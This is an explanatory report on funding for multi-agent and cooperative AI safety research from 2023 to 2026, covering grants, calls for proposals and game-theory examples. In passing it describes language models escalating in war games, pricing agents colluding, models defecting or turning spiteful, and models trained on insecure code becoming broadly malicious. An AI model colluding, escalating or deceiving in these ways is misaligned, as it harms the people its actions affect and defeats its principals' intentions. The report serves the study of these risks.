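# Funding for multi-agent AI safety research, 2023 to 2026

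## What multi-agent safety is and who paid for it before 2023

Multi-agent AI safety is research on risks that arise from interactions between AI systems. Most AI safety work examines whether a single model does what its developers intend and tries to correct it where it does not. Multi-agent researchers study how interactions between systems could cause harm even if each system behaves as intended. Grants have paid for much of this work, first from one charity founded for the purpose in 2021 and later from other philanthropies, AI companies and government agencies. The field's funding history therefore partly shows which questions researchers took up.

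### How two safe systems can cause harm together

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which two AI drivers were trained on conflicting rules for emergency vehicles. Both drivers were copies of GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI. One was trained further on the American rule of pulling over to the right, and the other on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Another model, GPT-4 Vision, turned pictures of road scenes into descriptions, which the drivers used to choose their actions. They failed to clear a path for the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the further training.

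Each specialised model's rule works on a road where everyone follows it, so testing the American model among American drivers would reveal no problem. The failures come from pairing the two models, not from a fault in either one. These failures don't indicate how often similar ones would happen in real traffic, because the researchers picked two conventions they knew would clash, and two cars that could exchange a message beforehand would presumably agree on a side.

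Hammond and colleagues call this kind of failure, among agents with the same goal, miscoordination. They expect it to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They are less hopeful about conflict, which they define as a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. They are also less hopeful about collusion, which is cooperation that people do not want, as when pricing programs keep prices high together. In both cases, more capable systems may produce worse results because the agents' goals work against the outcome people want.

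### Agents, principals and mixed motives

In this literature, an agent is an AI system that acts with some autonomy towards a goal, though nobody has drawn a sharp line between agents and other AI systems. A language-model agent is a large language model that takes actions to complete tasks, usually with tools and memory. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. A company that runs fifty agents in its own warehouse is their only principal, and it can retrain or switch off all of them. In a multi-principal setting, agents deployed by different principals interact, as when a shopper's assistant negotiates with a retailer's. Nobody controls all the agents, so the simplest remedy, retraining them all or switching them all off, is unavailable. Hammond and colleagues point out that an intervention that needs every agent to use the same learning algorithm will probably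 not help when self-interested companies develop their agents independently.

Alignment, the effort to make a system pursue what its principal intends, does not solve the problem either. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) describe alignment as a "vertical" coordination problem, with a clear principal at the top. "Horizontal" problems involve several principals whose preferences all count. If two principals are in conflict, agents perfectly faithful to them will continue the conflict, perhaps faster and with better tools.

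Game theorists call any situation a game if each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. In a game of pure common interest, such as the driving example, both sides want the same thing. In chess, whatever one player gains the other loses. A mixed-motive game falls between these extremes because the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard case. Suppose two companies fish the same lake and each lets an agent decide how much to catch. The payoffs here are invented for illustration, with company A's listed before company B's.

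| | B holds back | B overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A overfishes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by overfishing and 3 by holding back. If B overfishes, A gets 1 by overfishing and 0 by holding back. Overfishing is better for A whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B, so both overfish and each gets 1 when both could have had 3. Any four payoffs in the same order (5 > 3 > 1 > 0) lead to the same outcome, and making either agent better at serving its own principal does not change it.

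Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome of a mixed-motive game that lies off the Pareto frontier, meaning that somebody could gain without anybody else losing. The 1, 1 outcome is therefore conflict, but 5, 0 is not, because B could only gain at A's expense. This is slightly odd, since B's owners would surely object to getting nothing, but it distinguishes waste from unfairness.

### Theory, trained agents and language models

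Researchers have studied situations like the lake in three ways, and the difference between them matters for any claim about where the money went.

Theoretical work uses proofs to show what follows from a set of assumptions. Suppose the two companies meet every day, and each agent holds back until the other overfishes once, then overfishes forever. Holding back earns 3 a day, while cheating earns 5 on the first day and 1 on every later day. If each day counts δ times as much as the day before, with δ between 0 and 1, holding back is at least as good as cheating when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. Selfish agents can therefore keep cooperating if they give enough weight to the future. The result holds for any agents, human or machine, that satisfy the assumptions, but it is always uncertain whether real systems do. Much of the work on how AI agents could make believable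 promises, or inspect each other's workings before a deal, was still theoretical when Hammond and colleagues surveyed it in 2025.

Experiments in multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) don't require a proof. They train several agents by trial and error in a shared environment. Before 2023 these were usually small, purpose-built agents that could do nothing outside their simulation. In a simulated fishing lake, for example, the agents start by fishing more or less at random, receive a reward for each fish, and adjust over many rounds. The experimenter then changes one thing, such as adding a penalty for unequal catches, and measures whether the fish survive. Penalties of this kind did improve cooperation in simulated dilemmas. Other researchers have built agents that account for how their own moves change what an opponent learns. However, Hammond and colleagues found that methods by which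 agents learn to give each other incentives had worked only with relatively simple agents and environments, and they saw no real transfer to language-model agents.

In a language-model experiment, the researcher usually describes a situation in words to an existing model and records what it does. GovSim, a test by Piatti and colleagues that Hammond and colleagues summarise, puts language models in charge of a shared lake, a common pasture and a polluting industry. Of 15 models, even the most advanced sustained the resource in only 54 per cent of cases. In a war game by Rivera and colleagues, models controlled eight imaginary nations, and all five models tested showed some form of escalation, including from neutral starting conditions. The main appeal of such results is that they concern the kind of system companies deploy. However, they become outdated quickly, and a different description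 of the lake might produce different behaviour.

MARL work is already experimental, so a funder can move from theory to experiments without funding language model research, by paying for work on small trained agents instead of proofs. Switching from those agents to language models changes the subjects of the experiments, but may not change how much theory the funder supports. Both changes could happen at once, and people who say that the field "became empirical" tend not to distinguish between them.

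### The $15 million commitment of 2021

Computer scientists had studied interacting agents since the 1970s, long before anyone set up a fund for multi-agent safety. Dafoe and seven colleagues complained that machine learning had concentrated on the wrong games. Seven of the eight listed DeepMind as an affiliation. The field's famous successes, in chess, go, poker and StarCraft, came in games of pure conflict, which are mathematically convenient but offer no chance to learn cooperation. By their count, papers in machine learning and reinforcement learning directed around 10 to 15 per cent of their citations of multi-agent work to studies of pure conflict, against 2 per cent for economics papers and 4 per cent for other multi-agent research. They sorted the papers by keyword, so the figures are rough, but the gap is wide.

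They proposed a field called cooperative AI, which would help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a narrower version of this goal, building artificial learners that achieve high joint welfare in social dilemmas, where selfish incentives work against the common good. It treats games of pure common interest as an easy case that doesn't address the hard problems of cooperation.

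Funding soon followed. On 4 May 2021, Dafoe and five co-authors published a commentary in *Nature*, which the University of Waterloo lists under the title "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a charity with an initial commitment of $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, was announced at the same time. Its prospective trustees were Dafoe, Eric Horvitz, Gillian Hadfield, Dario Amodei and Ruairi Donnelly. The $15 million was a total with no yearly budget specified, and CAIF's pages call it both a commitment and an endowment.

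The donor has changed its name twice. According to the user-written *Polaris Ventures* entry on EA Forum, a discussion site, it is a Swiss nonprofit that began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had about $200 million in assets. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures, and the Cooperative AI Foundation credits the original $15 million to it under that name. According to EA Forum, its grants in 2025 totaled about $30 million across all its causes, and its past investments include the AI developer Anthropic.

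The donor's public statement in 2021 gave a very general reason for the gift, which was to improve "the quality of life of future generations". Its adviser, the Center on Long-Term Risk, gave a more specific one. The Center is a British charity that works against s-risks, or risks of astronomical suffering, and its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* claims that its advice to this donor contributed to the growth of cooperative AI. In a post on its multi-agent work, the Center argued that some of the largest s-risks, in expectation, are those in which agents deliberately cause great suffering, and that one of the most promising ways to prevent them is to influence the design of very powerful AI systems so that they cooperate better. It also argued that more cooperative systems are good for nearly everyone who cares about the long-run future, whether or not they worry about extreme suffering.

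Conflict could lead to deliberate harm through threats. An agent may commit itself to doing something terrible unless the other side yields, even though it would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. If the other side has committed itself never to yield, the threat is carried out although neither side wanted that. Research on bargaining and commitment between AI systems might prevent such an outcome while the systems are still weak enough to redesign.

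We can infer fairly safely that this reasoning motivated the donor in 2021. The EA Forum now lists reducing existential risks from conflict among Macroscopic's aims, with cooperative AI as the example of how to do it. Jesse Clifton, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda on conflict between AI systems, is also a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic and a trustee of CAIF. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists Macroscopic among its donors.

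A donor with this worry has reason to be selective about what counts as "cooperation". An agent that understands others well can also deceive them, and the ability to keep a promise is similar to the ability to carry out a threat. The Cooperative AI Foundation therefore says it favours "differential progress", meaning research that advances skills which raise everyone's welfare more than it advances skills useful for deception or coercion. The foundation relies heavily on this distinction, but it is hard to tell in advance whether a given project meets the standard.

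### How a call for proposals works

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) made its first two grants before it could take general applications, according to its *Announcements* page. One went to a game-theory laboratory and the other to a specialist in multi-agent reinforcement learning. Funders awarded most of the money discussed from here on through calls for proposals, which are public invitations to apply.

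A call for proposals first sets out its scope, meaning the problems the funder wants studied, and then its exclusions. One call from the Cooperative AI Foundation asked for research with a clear path to very large-scale benefits and gave lower priority to narrower applications, such as coordination between autonomous vehicles. A project to fix the driving failure described above might well have struggled to get funding under that call, although the failure illustrates the field's central idea.

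The call also sets limits on money and time. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* describes a joint call, opened in 2026, that offered up to $300,000 in one tier and up to $1 million in another. Usually, staff first remove proposals outside the scope, then experts score the rest and the funder makes the final choice. Some funders ask for a short outline before the full proposal. CAIF says it judges proposals on importance, neglectedness and tractability. Neglectedness counts against a good project if several laboratories are already racing to do it, because the result would arrive without CAIF's money.

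A call for proposals shows what a funder wanted, but the funder can choose only from the proposals it receives, so its grant list may look different. If no theorists apply, it makes no theory grants, even if the call strongly encouraged them to apply.

The other funders in this history are these:

- Schmidt Sciences is the science philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his wife Wendy.
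- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, and Google.org is the company's charitable arm.
- The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British government body that pays for high-risk research.
- The Foresight Institute is an American nonprofit for emerging technologies; Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* on multi-agent security seeks work on preventing collusion and on group coordination.
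- The AI Safety Fund dates from late 2023, when leading AI developers and philanthropies started it with over $10 million, according to the fund's own text as Longterm Wiki reproduces it.
- Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until it changed its name, is a large American grantmaker with a general AI safety programme.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a government institute that tests frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, and also gives research grants.

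## The case for funding theory and simple learning agents

When the Cooperative AI Foundation chose its first grants in 2021, few researchers were building agents out of language models, so it passed over little work of that kind by funding game theory and small learning agents. By 2023 it could choose between the two. The best argument for continuing to fund theory is that the agents that could cause catastrophic conflict don't exist yet, and nobody knows how closely they will resemble present models.

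### Results that outlast present models

Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) sets out a research agenda for preventing failures of cooperation among AI systems that could change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton could not say when such systems would arrive, or whether they would be single powerful agents or collections of narrow tools with people still in charge. He therefore discussed conflict in fairly abstract terms and preferred questions that would matter under many of these possibilities. A proof about agents that can make binding promises applies to any system that can make them, while a finding about one neural network is useful only if the dangerous systems behave like that network.

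Later evidence partly supports his argument. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a September 2026 post, Tewolde reports that recent language models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas. Of the six models he and his colleagues tested, only GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, sometimes cooperated. A researcher who had concluded from GPT-4o that language models sometimes cooperate unprompted would have been wrong about its successors.

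Theorists can also study abilities that current systems lack. Clifton expected AI systems to differ from people in how credibly they can make commitments, how easily they can modify themselves or create successors, and how well they can model other agents. Experimenters have to wait for systems with these abilities, but waiting may do harm, because Clifton suggested that early engineering choices, such as whether developers make parts of a system transparent to other systems, could determine which peaceful ways of bargaining are available later.

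He illustrates a general result with an example from the political scientist Robert Powell. Two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each of them. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and a war would cost each side *c*. Fighting is therefore worth *pd* − *c* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to the second. If both trust a simulator that gives the same odds, they can let one simulated war decide who gets the territory. This is worth *pd* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* to the second, because neither bears the cost of a real war. If the territory is worth 100, the first country has a 60 per cent chance of winning and a war costs each side 20, they can expect 60 and 40 from the simulator but only 40 and 20 from the war.

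The reasoning holds whenever fighting causes any loss, for machines as well as states. It fails if the two sides disagree about the odds or if the loser will not hand over the territory. Clifton concluded that the most plausible reasons for rational parties to fight are private information and promises that the other side cannot believe.

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives another example, in which testing agents one at a time would be misleading however the agents were built. Two agents each supply half of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse half, so its quality *q* is the lower of the two choices, and people want *q* to be high. Each agent's payoff is *q* plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality, or 2 if the two tie.

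If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, because it loses 1 in quality and gains 2 in bonus. The same incentive exists at every level above 0, so the only equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither agent gains by switching alone) is 0 and 0, where each agent gets 2. The agents would also fall to 0 on a scale of 7,000, where a bonus of 4 is relatively much smaller and each agent would look almost perfectly aligned. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms would also end up at 0.

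Dafoe and colleagues made a broader argument from generality. They defined their field by the kind of problem it studies rather than the kind of machine, and found that problem in settings ranging from motorway driving to pandemic preparedness. Their argument supports general research on cooperation, but not theory in particular.

### Programs that read each other's code

Programs playing a prisoner's dilemma can in principle inspect each other's code, whereas people have no such access to each other's minds. This changes what selfish players can achieve, even if they meet only once.

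Suppose the two fishing companies described earlier share the lake for a single day, so neither can punish the other tomorrow. Each company submits a program that receives the other program's text and then chooses whether to hold back or overfish. Game theorists call this a program game. One suitable program holds back if the other program is identical to it and overfishes otherwise. If both companies submit it, both hold back and get 3. A company that submits anything else faces a program that overfishes, so it gets at most 1. Neither company gains by switching, so they can cooperate without a court or a second meeting.

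Conitzer and Oesterheld concede that this equilibrium is fragile, because the companies must submit exactly the same program. One extra space in the text could make both overfish. Oesterheld had already proposed a sturdier program. It holds back with a probability of 1 per cent, and otherwise runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result. The 1 per cent chance keeps two such programs from running each other forever. The chain of runs stops after about a hundred on average, when a program holds back without running the other, and every earlier program in the chain copies that choice.

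A company can't profit by exploiting the 1 per cent. If it submits a program that always overfishes, the other side holds back only once in a hundred games, so the company's average payoff is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04, compared with 3 if it cooperated. Other theorists have designed programs that cooperate only if they can prove that their opponent will cooperate too.

Clifton pointed out that a robot may defect even if its program returns "cooperate", so its opponent needs some way to verify that the code determines what the robot does. Language models add another difficulty, because they consist mostly of billions of numbers from which nobody can reliably infer intentions. Oesterheld's program only has to run its opponent, without having to understand it, so it may suit such models better than a program that needs a proof. However, each company would have to give its rival a working copy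 of its agent, which few companies would want to do.

### Restrictive assumptions and the theorists' reply

The Cooperative AI Foundation raises the main objection in its own guidance for applicants, which counts theoretical analyses as less relevant when their assumptions are so restrictive that they probably reveal nothing about real advanced AI. Program games are clearly open to this objection. Clifton noted in 2020 that researchers had mostly studied them with two players and one round.

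Proving that cooperation is possible doesn't show that agents will cooperate. In the program game, two programs that always overfish are also in equilibrium, because neither company gains by changing only its own program. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite experiments in which standard learning algorithms reached mutual defection in both repeated games and program games. In earlier work on players in a social network, Conitzer and Catherine Moon found that a gradual change in conditions could cause a sudden drop from full cooperation to none.

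Clifton worried that theory could do damage. Some critics believe idealised models of rationality did more harm than good in Cold War strategy, and a better understanding of credible commitment might make threats more effective. He also asked whether such work would influence how people govern AI at all. He treated these concerns as questions for research rather than reasons to stop.

Theorists usually reply by weakening the assumptions, as Oesterheld did when he replaced the requirement for identical programs. They can also point out that CAIF, elsewhere in its guidance, counts it against a project if its results depend heavily on properties of existing systems that are likely to change. By that standard, an experiment on this year's language models needs as much justification as a theorem.

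Researchers can study which equilibrium agents will reach by training small learning agents in a game with several equilibria and observing where they settle. Conitzer and Oesterheld mention multi-agent reinforcement learning research seeking algorithms that learn better equilibria. Results from small agents may not carry over to larger ones.

I find the reply convincing where theory helps someone design an arrangement, such as a contract or a disclosure rule, because a designer needs to know what is possible. It is much weaker where theory is meant to predict what particular agents will do.

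### What the Cooperative AI Foundation paid for

The Cooperative AI Foundation lists seven grants of this kind. Some combine theory with MARL, so the table's labels are approximate.

| Recipient | Sum | Years | Kind of work | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), Carnegie Mellon | $500,000 | 2021–2025 | Theory | Decision and game theory for advanced agents |
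| Foerster Lab for AI Research (FLAIR), Oxford | £166,370 | 2021–2023 | MARL | Agents that take account of how others learn |
| Akbir Khan, University College London | £10,000 | 2023 | MARL | Opponent shaping |
| Joseph Halpern, Cornell | $123,682 | 2023–2025 | Theory | Intention |
| Wolfram Barfuss, Bonn | €172,000 | 2023–2025 | Theory and MARL | Spontaneous cooperation in large groups |
| Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes, Harvard | $140,000 | 2024 | Theory and MARL | Commitment by a leader |
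| Ariel Procaccia, Harvard | $233,264 | 2024–2025 | Theory | Policy aggregation |

FOCAL is Conitzer's laboratory. Conitzer (2023) said in a talk, *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, that the lab studies how the differences between AI systems and people might help to avoid game-theoretic tragedies. When the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) announced its grant to FOCAL, it said that the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now Macroscopic Ventures, would provide another $3 million. That is six times CAIF's grant and more than all seven grants in the table combined.

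The Oxford grant paid for one postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt, and helped a new laboratory grow faster. Khan's much smaller grant supported related work on opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its moves partly to guide what its opponent learns. He tested existing methods with new learners and extended them to more complex games.

Halpern set out to define intention, including the shared intention of a group, and to find ways for agents to signal what they intend and to punish unreliable signals. Gerstgrasser and Parkes studied games in which a leader commits to a strategy before the others respond, and looked for commitments that would make the others cooperate. Both projects address Clifton's problem of promises that nobody can believe. Barfuss asked when large groups of learning agents start to cooperate without being designed to.

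Procaccia's project fits less well, because it concerns one AI policy that must serve many people rather than several AI systems in conflict. One of his methods chooses the policy with the highest product of everyone's utilities. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies every policy's product by ten and leaves the ranking unchanged, so nobody gains influence by claiming to care ten times as much.

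Five of these seven grants began in 2023 or 2024, so CAIF kept funding theory and small agents after it could fund work on language models. Several of the seven are also near the size of CAIF's median grant, which its guidance at one stage put at about £150,000.

### Conflict reduction at the Center on Long-Term Risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk, where Clifton wrote his agenda, does its own research and runs a fund for outside researchers. Its *CLR Fund* page lists 18 grants from January 2023 to March 2026, all small. The largest, £39,180, paid for a master's degree in the philosophy of science.

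Few of the 18 deal directly with conflict between AI systems, and those that do are mostly theoretical. Samuel Martin received £26,000 to connect multi-agent research with scenarios of extreme suffering. Nathaniel Sauerberg received $15,277 and Sung En Chiang £2,000 for work on safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave no side worse off than it would have been without them, however the bargaining turns out.

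Clifton's agenda describes an early version of this idea, the surrogate goal. In his example, the target of a threat loses 5 if it gives in and 10 if it refuses and the threat is carried out. Suppose the target first adopts an extra goal that it does not really value, and makes that goal slightly easier to threaten than its real ones. A rational threatener will then threaten the extra goal, and if bargaining fails, carrying out the threat destroys nothing the target really values. The target has to make the change credible, or the threatener will ignore it.

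Only two of the 18 grants clearly paid for research on language models' behaviour: £9,000 for tests of punitive behaviour in 2024 and $1,300 for work on harmful traits in 2025. In 2021, the fund paid $251,060 for Michael Wellman's research on bargaining agents at the University of Michigan and $81,000 for Nisan Stiennon to prove theorems about what it means to cooperate. The managers disagreed about the merit of Wellman's project but decided it was "a bet worth taking". The fund's large grants for theory and simple agents ended before 2023, and no language-model grants of similar size replaced them.

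The Center on Long-Term Risk's own researchers changed direction more clearly. Its *2025 Plans* committed most of its research effort to experiments with language models. The Center wanted to build a reputation in a field that outsiders could easily judge. It also wanted closer ties with AI companies and the wider safety community, because it expected many useful interventions to go through them. It did not claim that theory had failed. The possible topics included how models behave in long interactions with one another, but also how a single model acquires a "persona", or broad pattern of behaviour.

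The Center on Long-Term Risk chose to study personas. *Summer Update 2025* (Taylor, 2025) describes its research on why a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can become malicious more generally. This work moves from theory to experiments, but most of the experiments don't involve interacting agents. The research on spite is a partial exception, since a spiteful agent wants others to do badly. The Cooperative AI Foundation awarded Mia Taylor, the Center's interim research director, £74,344 to study how models acquire such goals. The Foresight Institute also supported the work, which included testing whether models trained on zero-sum games become spiteful in other settings (Center on Long-Term Risk, *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, 2025).

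Theoretical work continued on a smaller scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk sought $400,000 for 2026, partly to hire one to three experimental researchers and one conceptual researcher. Its *Summer Update 2026* reports that six of its eight summer fellows were working on personas and one on safe Pareto improvements, an area where "very limited capacity" was holding back progress. Even in that area, the Center had begun testing whether language models would make commitments that rule out such improvements later.

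The Center on Long-Term Risk names Macroscopic Ventures, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others, as donors, but its list does not show how much each gave or which kind of work each paid for. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises applications and evaluations to help donors choose what to support. It began in 2019 with about $2 million originally from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn.

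### Theory tested on language models

Tewolde's 2026 post shows theorists starting to study language models without giving up general results. Tewolde, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon with a CAIF fellowship, credits Conitzer with helping to shape the research. He asks how a platform designer can make cooperation worthwhile for agents whose goals the designer does not control.

He and his colleagues compare four mechanisms. Agents can meet repeatedly, see each other's reputations, delegate their decisions to a mediator, or sign contracts that make payments depend on what each agent does. The researchers prove that, among rational players, each mechanism can sustain any outcome that every player strictly prefers to an equilibrium of the original game.

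Suppose a contract for the fishing lake requires a company that overfishes to pay 3 to the other. If only B overfishes, B now gets 2 and A gets 3. If both overfish, the payments cancel and each still gets 1. A company that holds back gets 3 whatever the other does, while one that overfishes gets 2 or 1, so selfish companies hold back. A mediator can achieve the same result by holding back for both companies when both delegate to it, and overfishing on behalf of a company that delegates alone. This works much like the program that checks for an identical opponent, but nobody has to reveal any code.

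The theorem gives no reason to prefer one mechanism to another, but in experiments with more than 50,000 decisions, six language models did much better with some than with others. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (full cooperation), they averaged 0.072 with no mechanism, 0.587 with repetition, 0.695 with mediation and 0.801 with contracts. They averaged only 0.321 with reputation, and 0.227 when they received more information about past partners. Tewolde cautions that he tested particular versions of each mechanism, and that a better reputation system might change the order.

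The older theory is useful here, though in a smaller role than Clifton gave it. The theorem identifies mechanisms worth trying, and experiments show which of them current models can use. The theorem will still hold even if changes in models make the experimental rankings outdated.

Tewolde and his colleagues have also revived the idea from Conitzer and Oesterheld's agenda that an agent might cooperate with a near-copy of itself. If two agents reason alike, one agent's decision to cooperate is evidence that the other will too. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a good reason to cooperate, since neither decision causes the other. In the experiments, language models generally cooperated more when told that their opponent was similar to them. They cooperated about as much when the similarity score was arbitrary as when it came from a meaningful test, so they were cooperating even when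 the score gave no evidence about what their opponent would do.

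## The case for testing how language models cooperate: the Cooperative AI Foundation, 2023 to 2025

Companies already build agents on language models, and they may well build more advanced agents the same way. If they do, researchers can learn something about future conflicts by measuring what present models can do to one another and what they tend to do. Developers could also use the results when training later models. Between 2023 and 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation came to favour this kind of measurement, although it still accepted proposals for theory and for work on small learning agents.

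The Cooperative AI Foundation argued in its strategy for 2024 that AI agents were beginning to act in the real world, but that only a tiny fraction of AI research capacity went into understanding and testing their interactions. The strategy doesn't mention language models, but the foundation was already funding a study of them that began in 2023, on the grounds that recent progress had shown how powerful they could be. The foundation hoped that a better understanding of their abilities would help people defend against models capable of deception or coercion.

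The Foundation made evaluation its first priority in 2025, but it took seriously the theorists' worry that evaluation results soon become outdated. It therefore required applicants to explain why their results should hold for more advanced agents.

### A broad call that left money unspent

The Cooperative AI Foundation opened a regular grant programme in 2024, with deadlines in January, March, July and October. According to an ICTworks funding notice, projects had to address cooperation problems involving AI systems, produce results that could matter for the most advanced systems, and make a major contribution to socially beneficial AI. The Foundation otherwise kept the scope as wide as it could because the field was new. It listed preferred topics but encouraged applications on others. Most applicants spent 20 to 30 hours on a proposal of up to five pages, with a separate plan and budget.

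Few proposals succeeded. Cecilia Elena Tilli, the Cooperative AI Foundation's associate director for research and grants, reported in *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*, published in December 2024, that the Foundation had funded three proposals for about £660,000 in total. Two more, worth about £170,000, were awaiting revision. Tilli (2025) gave the year's total as £657,000 in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*. This was less than half the Foundation's grant budget, which must therefore have exceeded £1.3 million.

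A large majority of the proposals were out of scope, and many of the others did not match the Foundation's priorities. Of the three successful proposals, one went through a revision, and the Foundation attached conditions to the other two.

Tilli blamed the Foundation for failing to explain what cooperative AI is and which work it valued most. That probably explains the out-of-scope proposals, since few people would spend 20 hours on an application they knew to be ineligible. But some of the money may have gone unspent because few researchers could write a strong proposal, which clearer instructions would not change. Several applicants with promising ideas never resubmitted despite encouragement, while others took any comments as encouragement and resubmitted proposals that the Foundation was very unlikely to fund in any form.

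Reviewing was also expensive. Staff screened the applications, and outside advisers made the final recommendations to the trustees. Reviewers passed proposals they were unsure about to the next stage, so they spent a lot of effort on ones with little chance of success, and the Foundation had to bring in contractors to help. The advisers had other jobs, and different people served in different rounds. They had little opportunity to learn from earlier decisions, and nobody was directly accountable for the results.

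### Listed areas and a two-page first stage

For 2025 the Foundation replaced its open invitation with a list of research areas and required every applicant to choose at least one. It explained what it wanted in each area and what it would probably reject, so that researchers could judge whether a project fitted.

In its general guidance, *Research Grants 2025*, the Cooperative AI Foundation also tried to prevent common misunderstandings. It would not generally consider work on aligning one AI agent with one person, even though that is technically an interaction between two agents. Helping people cooperate to build AI did not necessarily count either. The Foundation was also much less likely to value work on agents that all share a goal, because it believed the most important failures happen between agents with different objectives.

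The application now had two stages. Everyone submitted a pre-proposal of up to two pages, and the Foundation invited a few applicants to write a full proposal. These applicants received comments during the review and could revise their proposals before the final decision, whereas in 2024 the comments had come with the decision. No proposal had passed unchanged that year, and many unsuccessful ones had contained good ideas, so the Foundation expected this exchange to produce more grants without lowering its standards. To make time for it, it planned two rounds a year instead of four.

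The Foundation also decided to reject more proposals early, even though it could not find enough good ones. Tilli argued that this could save reviewers about 40 per cent of their effort in the early stages, and that they would wrongly reject very few proposals because exceptional ones are easy to recognise. Reviewers could then spend the time helping the best applicants correct their mistakes, and could excuse faults that had previously led to rejection, such as missing technical detail. However, most unsuccessful applicants would no longer learn why they had been rejected. If it had time, the Foundation would still send comments to strong applicants in its priority areas and to especially promising early-career researchers.

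The Foundation's staff took over responsibility for the final recommendations from the advisers. Staff would see how earlier decisions had turned out and could be held accountable for them. The advisers still reviewed the shortlist and could make independent recommendations.

A new early-career track offered up to £100,000 for a project of up to 12 months, carried out mainly by one person. The Foundation considered how much a grant would help a promising researcher's career as well as the merits of the project, so a fairly modest project could win if it helped the right person stay in the field. If a shortage of researchers was part of the problem in 2024, the new track addressed it more directly than the list of areas did.

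By July 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation had listed three grants for projects starting that year, each for less than £75,000, and had made four more that it had not yet described. That makes at least seven, compared with three in 2024, although some of the seven may have been revised proposals from 2024 or have come from outside the call.

### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

The Foundation gave highest priority to evaluating cooperation-relevant capabilities and propensities. A capability is something a system can do that affects cooperation, such as making a credible commitment, and a propensity is something it tends to do, such as retaliating. One model may be able to deceive a trading partner but rarely do so, while another may try often and fail. To measure a capability, researchers try to get the model's best performance, but to measure a propensity, they have to observe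 what it does when nobody steers it toward or away from the behavior.

In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, the Cooperative AI Foundation warned that many capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve good or bad ends. The Foundation was therefore particularly likely to fund measurements that distinguish desirable uses of a capability from undesirable ones. It also wanted to know whether researchers can develop the beneficial capabilities without the harmful ones, an assumption behind its policy of differential progress.

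In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, the Cooperative AI Foundation distinguished a cooperative agent from a purely altruistic one, which others can exploit. To illustrate the difference, suppose an evaluator tests three agents over ten days at the fishing lake described earlier. The first always holds back. The second holds back on the first day and then copies whatever its partner did the day before. The third always overfishes. The table gives each agent's total payoff against each kind of partner.

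| Agent | Partner always holds back | Partner copies | Partner always overfishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always holds back | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Copies | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always overfishes | 50 | 14 | 10 |

If the evaluator uses only cooperative partners, the first two agents get the same score of 30. They differ only against the partner that always overfishes. The agent that always holds back gets nothing while that partner takes 50, whereas the copying agent loses only the first day. A test that rewards pure generosity would therefore favour agents that few companies would knowingly deploy, because others can exploit them so easily. The Foundation asked instead for propensities that lead to mutual benefit even when some agents are exploiters.

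The Foundation gave punitiveness as an example of a propensity that can be good or bad depending on the circumstances. If an agent responds to one offence by overfishing forever, its partner has a strong reason not to overfish. But if the partner overfishes once by mistake, the two will never cooperate again.

The Foundation also wanted to know where capabilities and propensities come from, but it expected to fund such work only if the researchers aimed at general conclusions about causes. For example, researchers could train several copies of a model that differ in one respect, such as how much retaliation the training data contain, and then compare them. Finding that one company's model is more vengeful than another's would not be enough, because the two models differ in many ways. The Foundation also asked whether a cooperative tendency survives further training, since developers may keep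 training a model after someone has tested it.

### Conditions for theory and small agents

Theorists could still apply, since in both priority areas the Foundation asked for definitions and rigorous arguments about whether a property is desirable, as well as tests. It was open to experiments on language models and to multi-agent reinforcement learning. In either case, applicants had to explain why they expected their results to apply to more advanced agents in complex settings.

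Some of the other areas especially suited theorists. In *Information Asymmetries and Transparency*, the Cooperative AI Foundation asked how access to an agent's source code could help people understand and control how far it cooperates, which is close to the problem of program games. In *Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties*, it invited theory and experiments on goals and abilities that appear only when agents interact.

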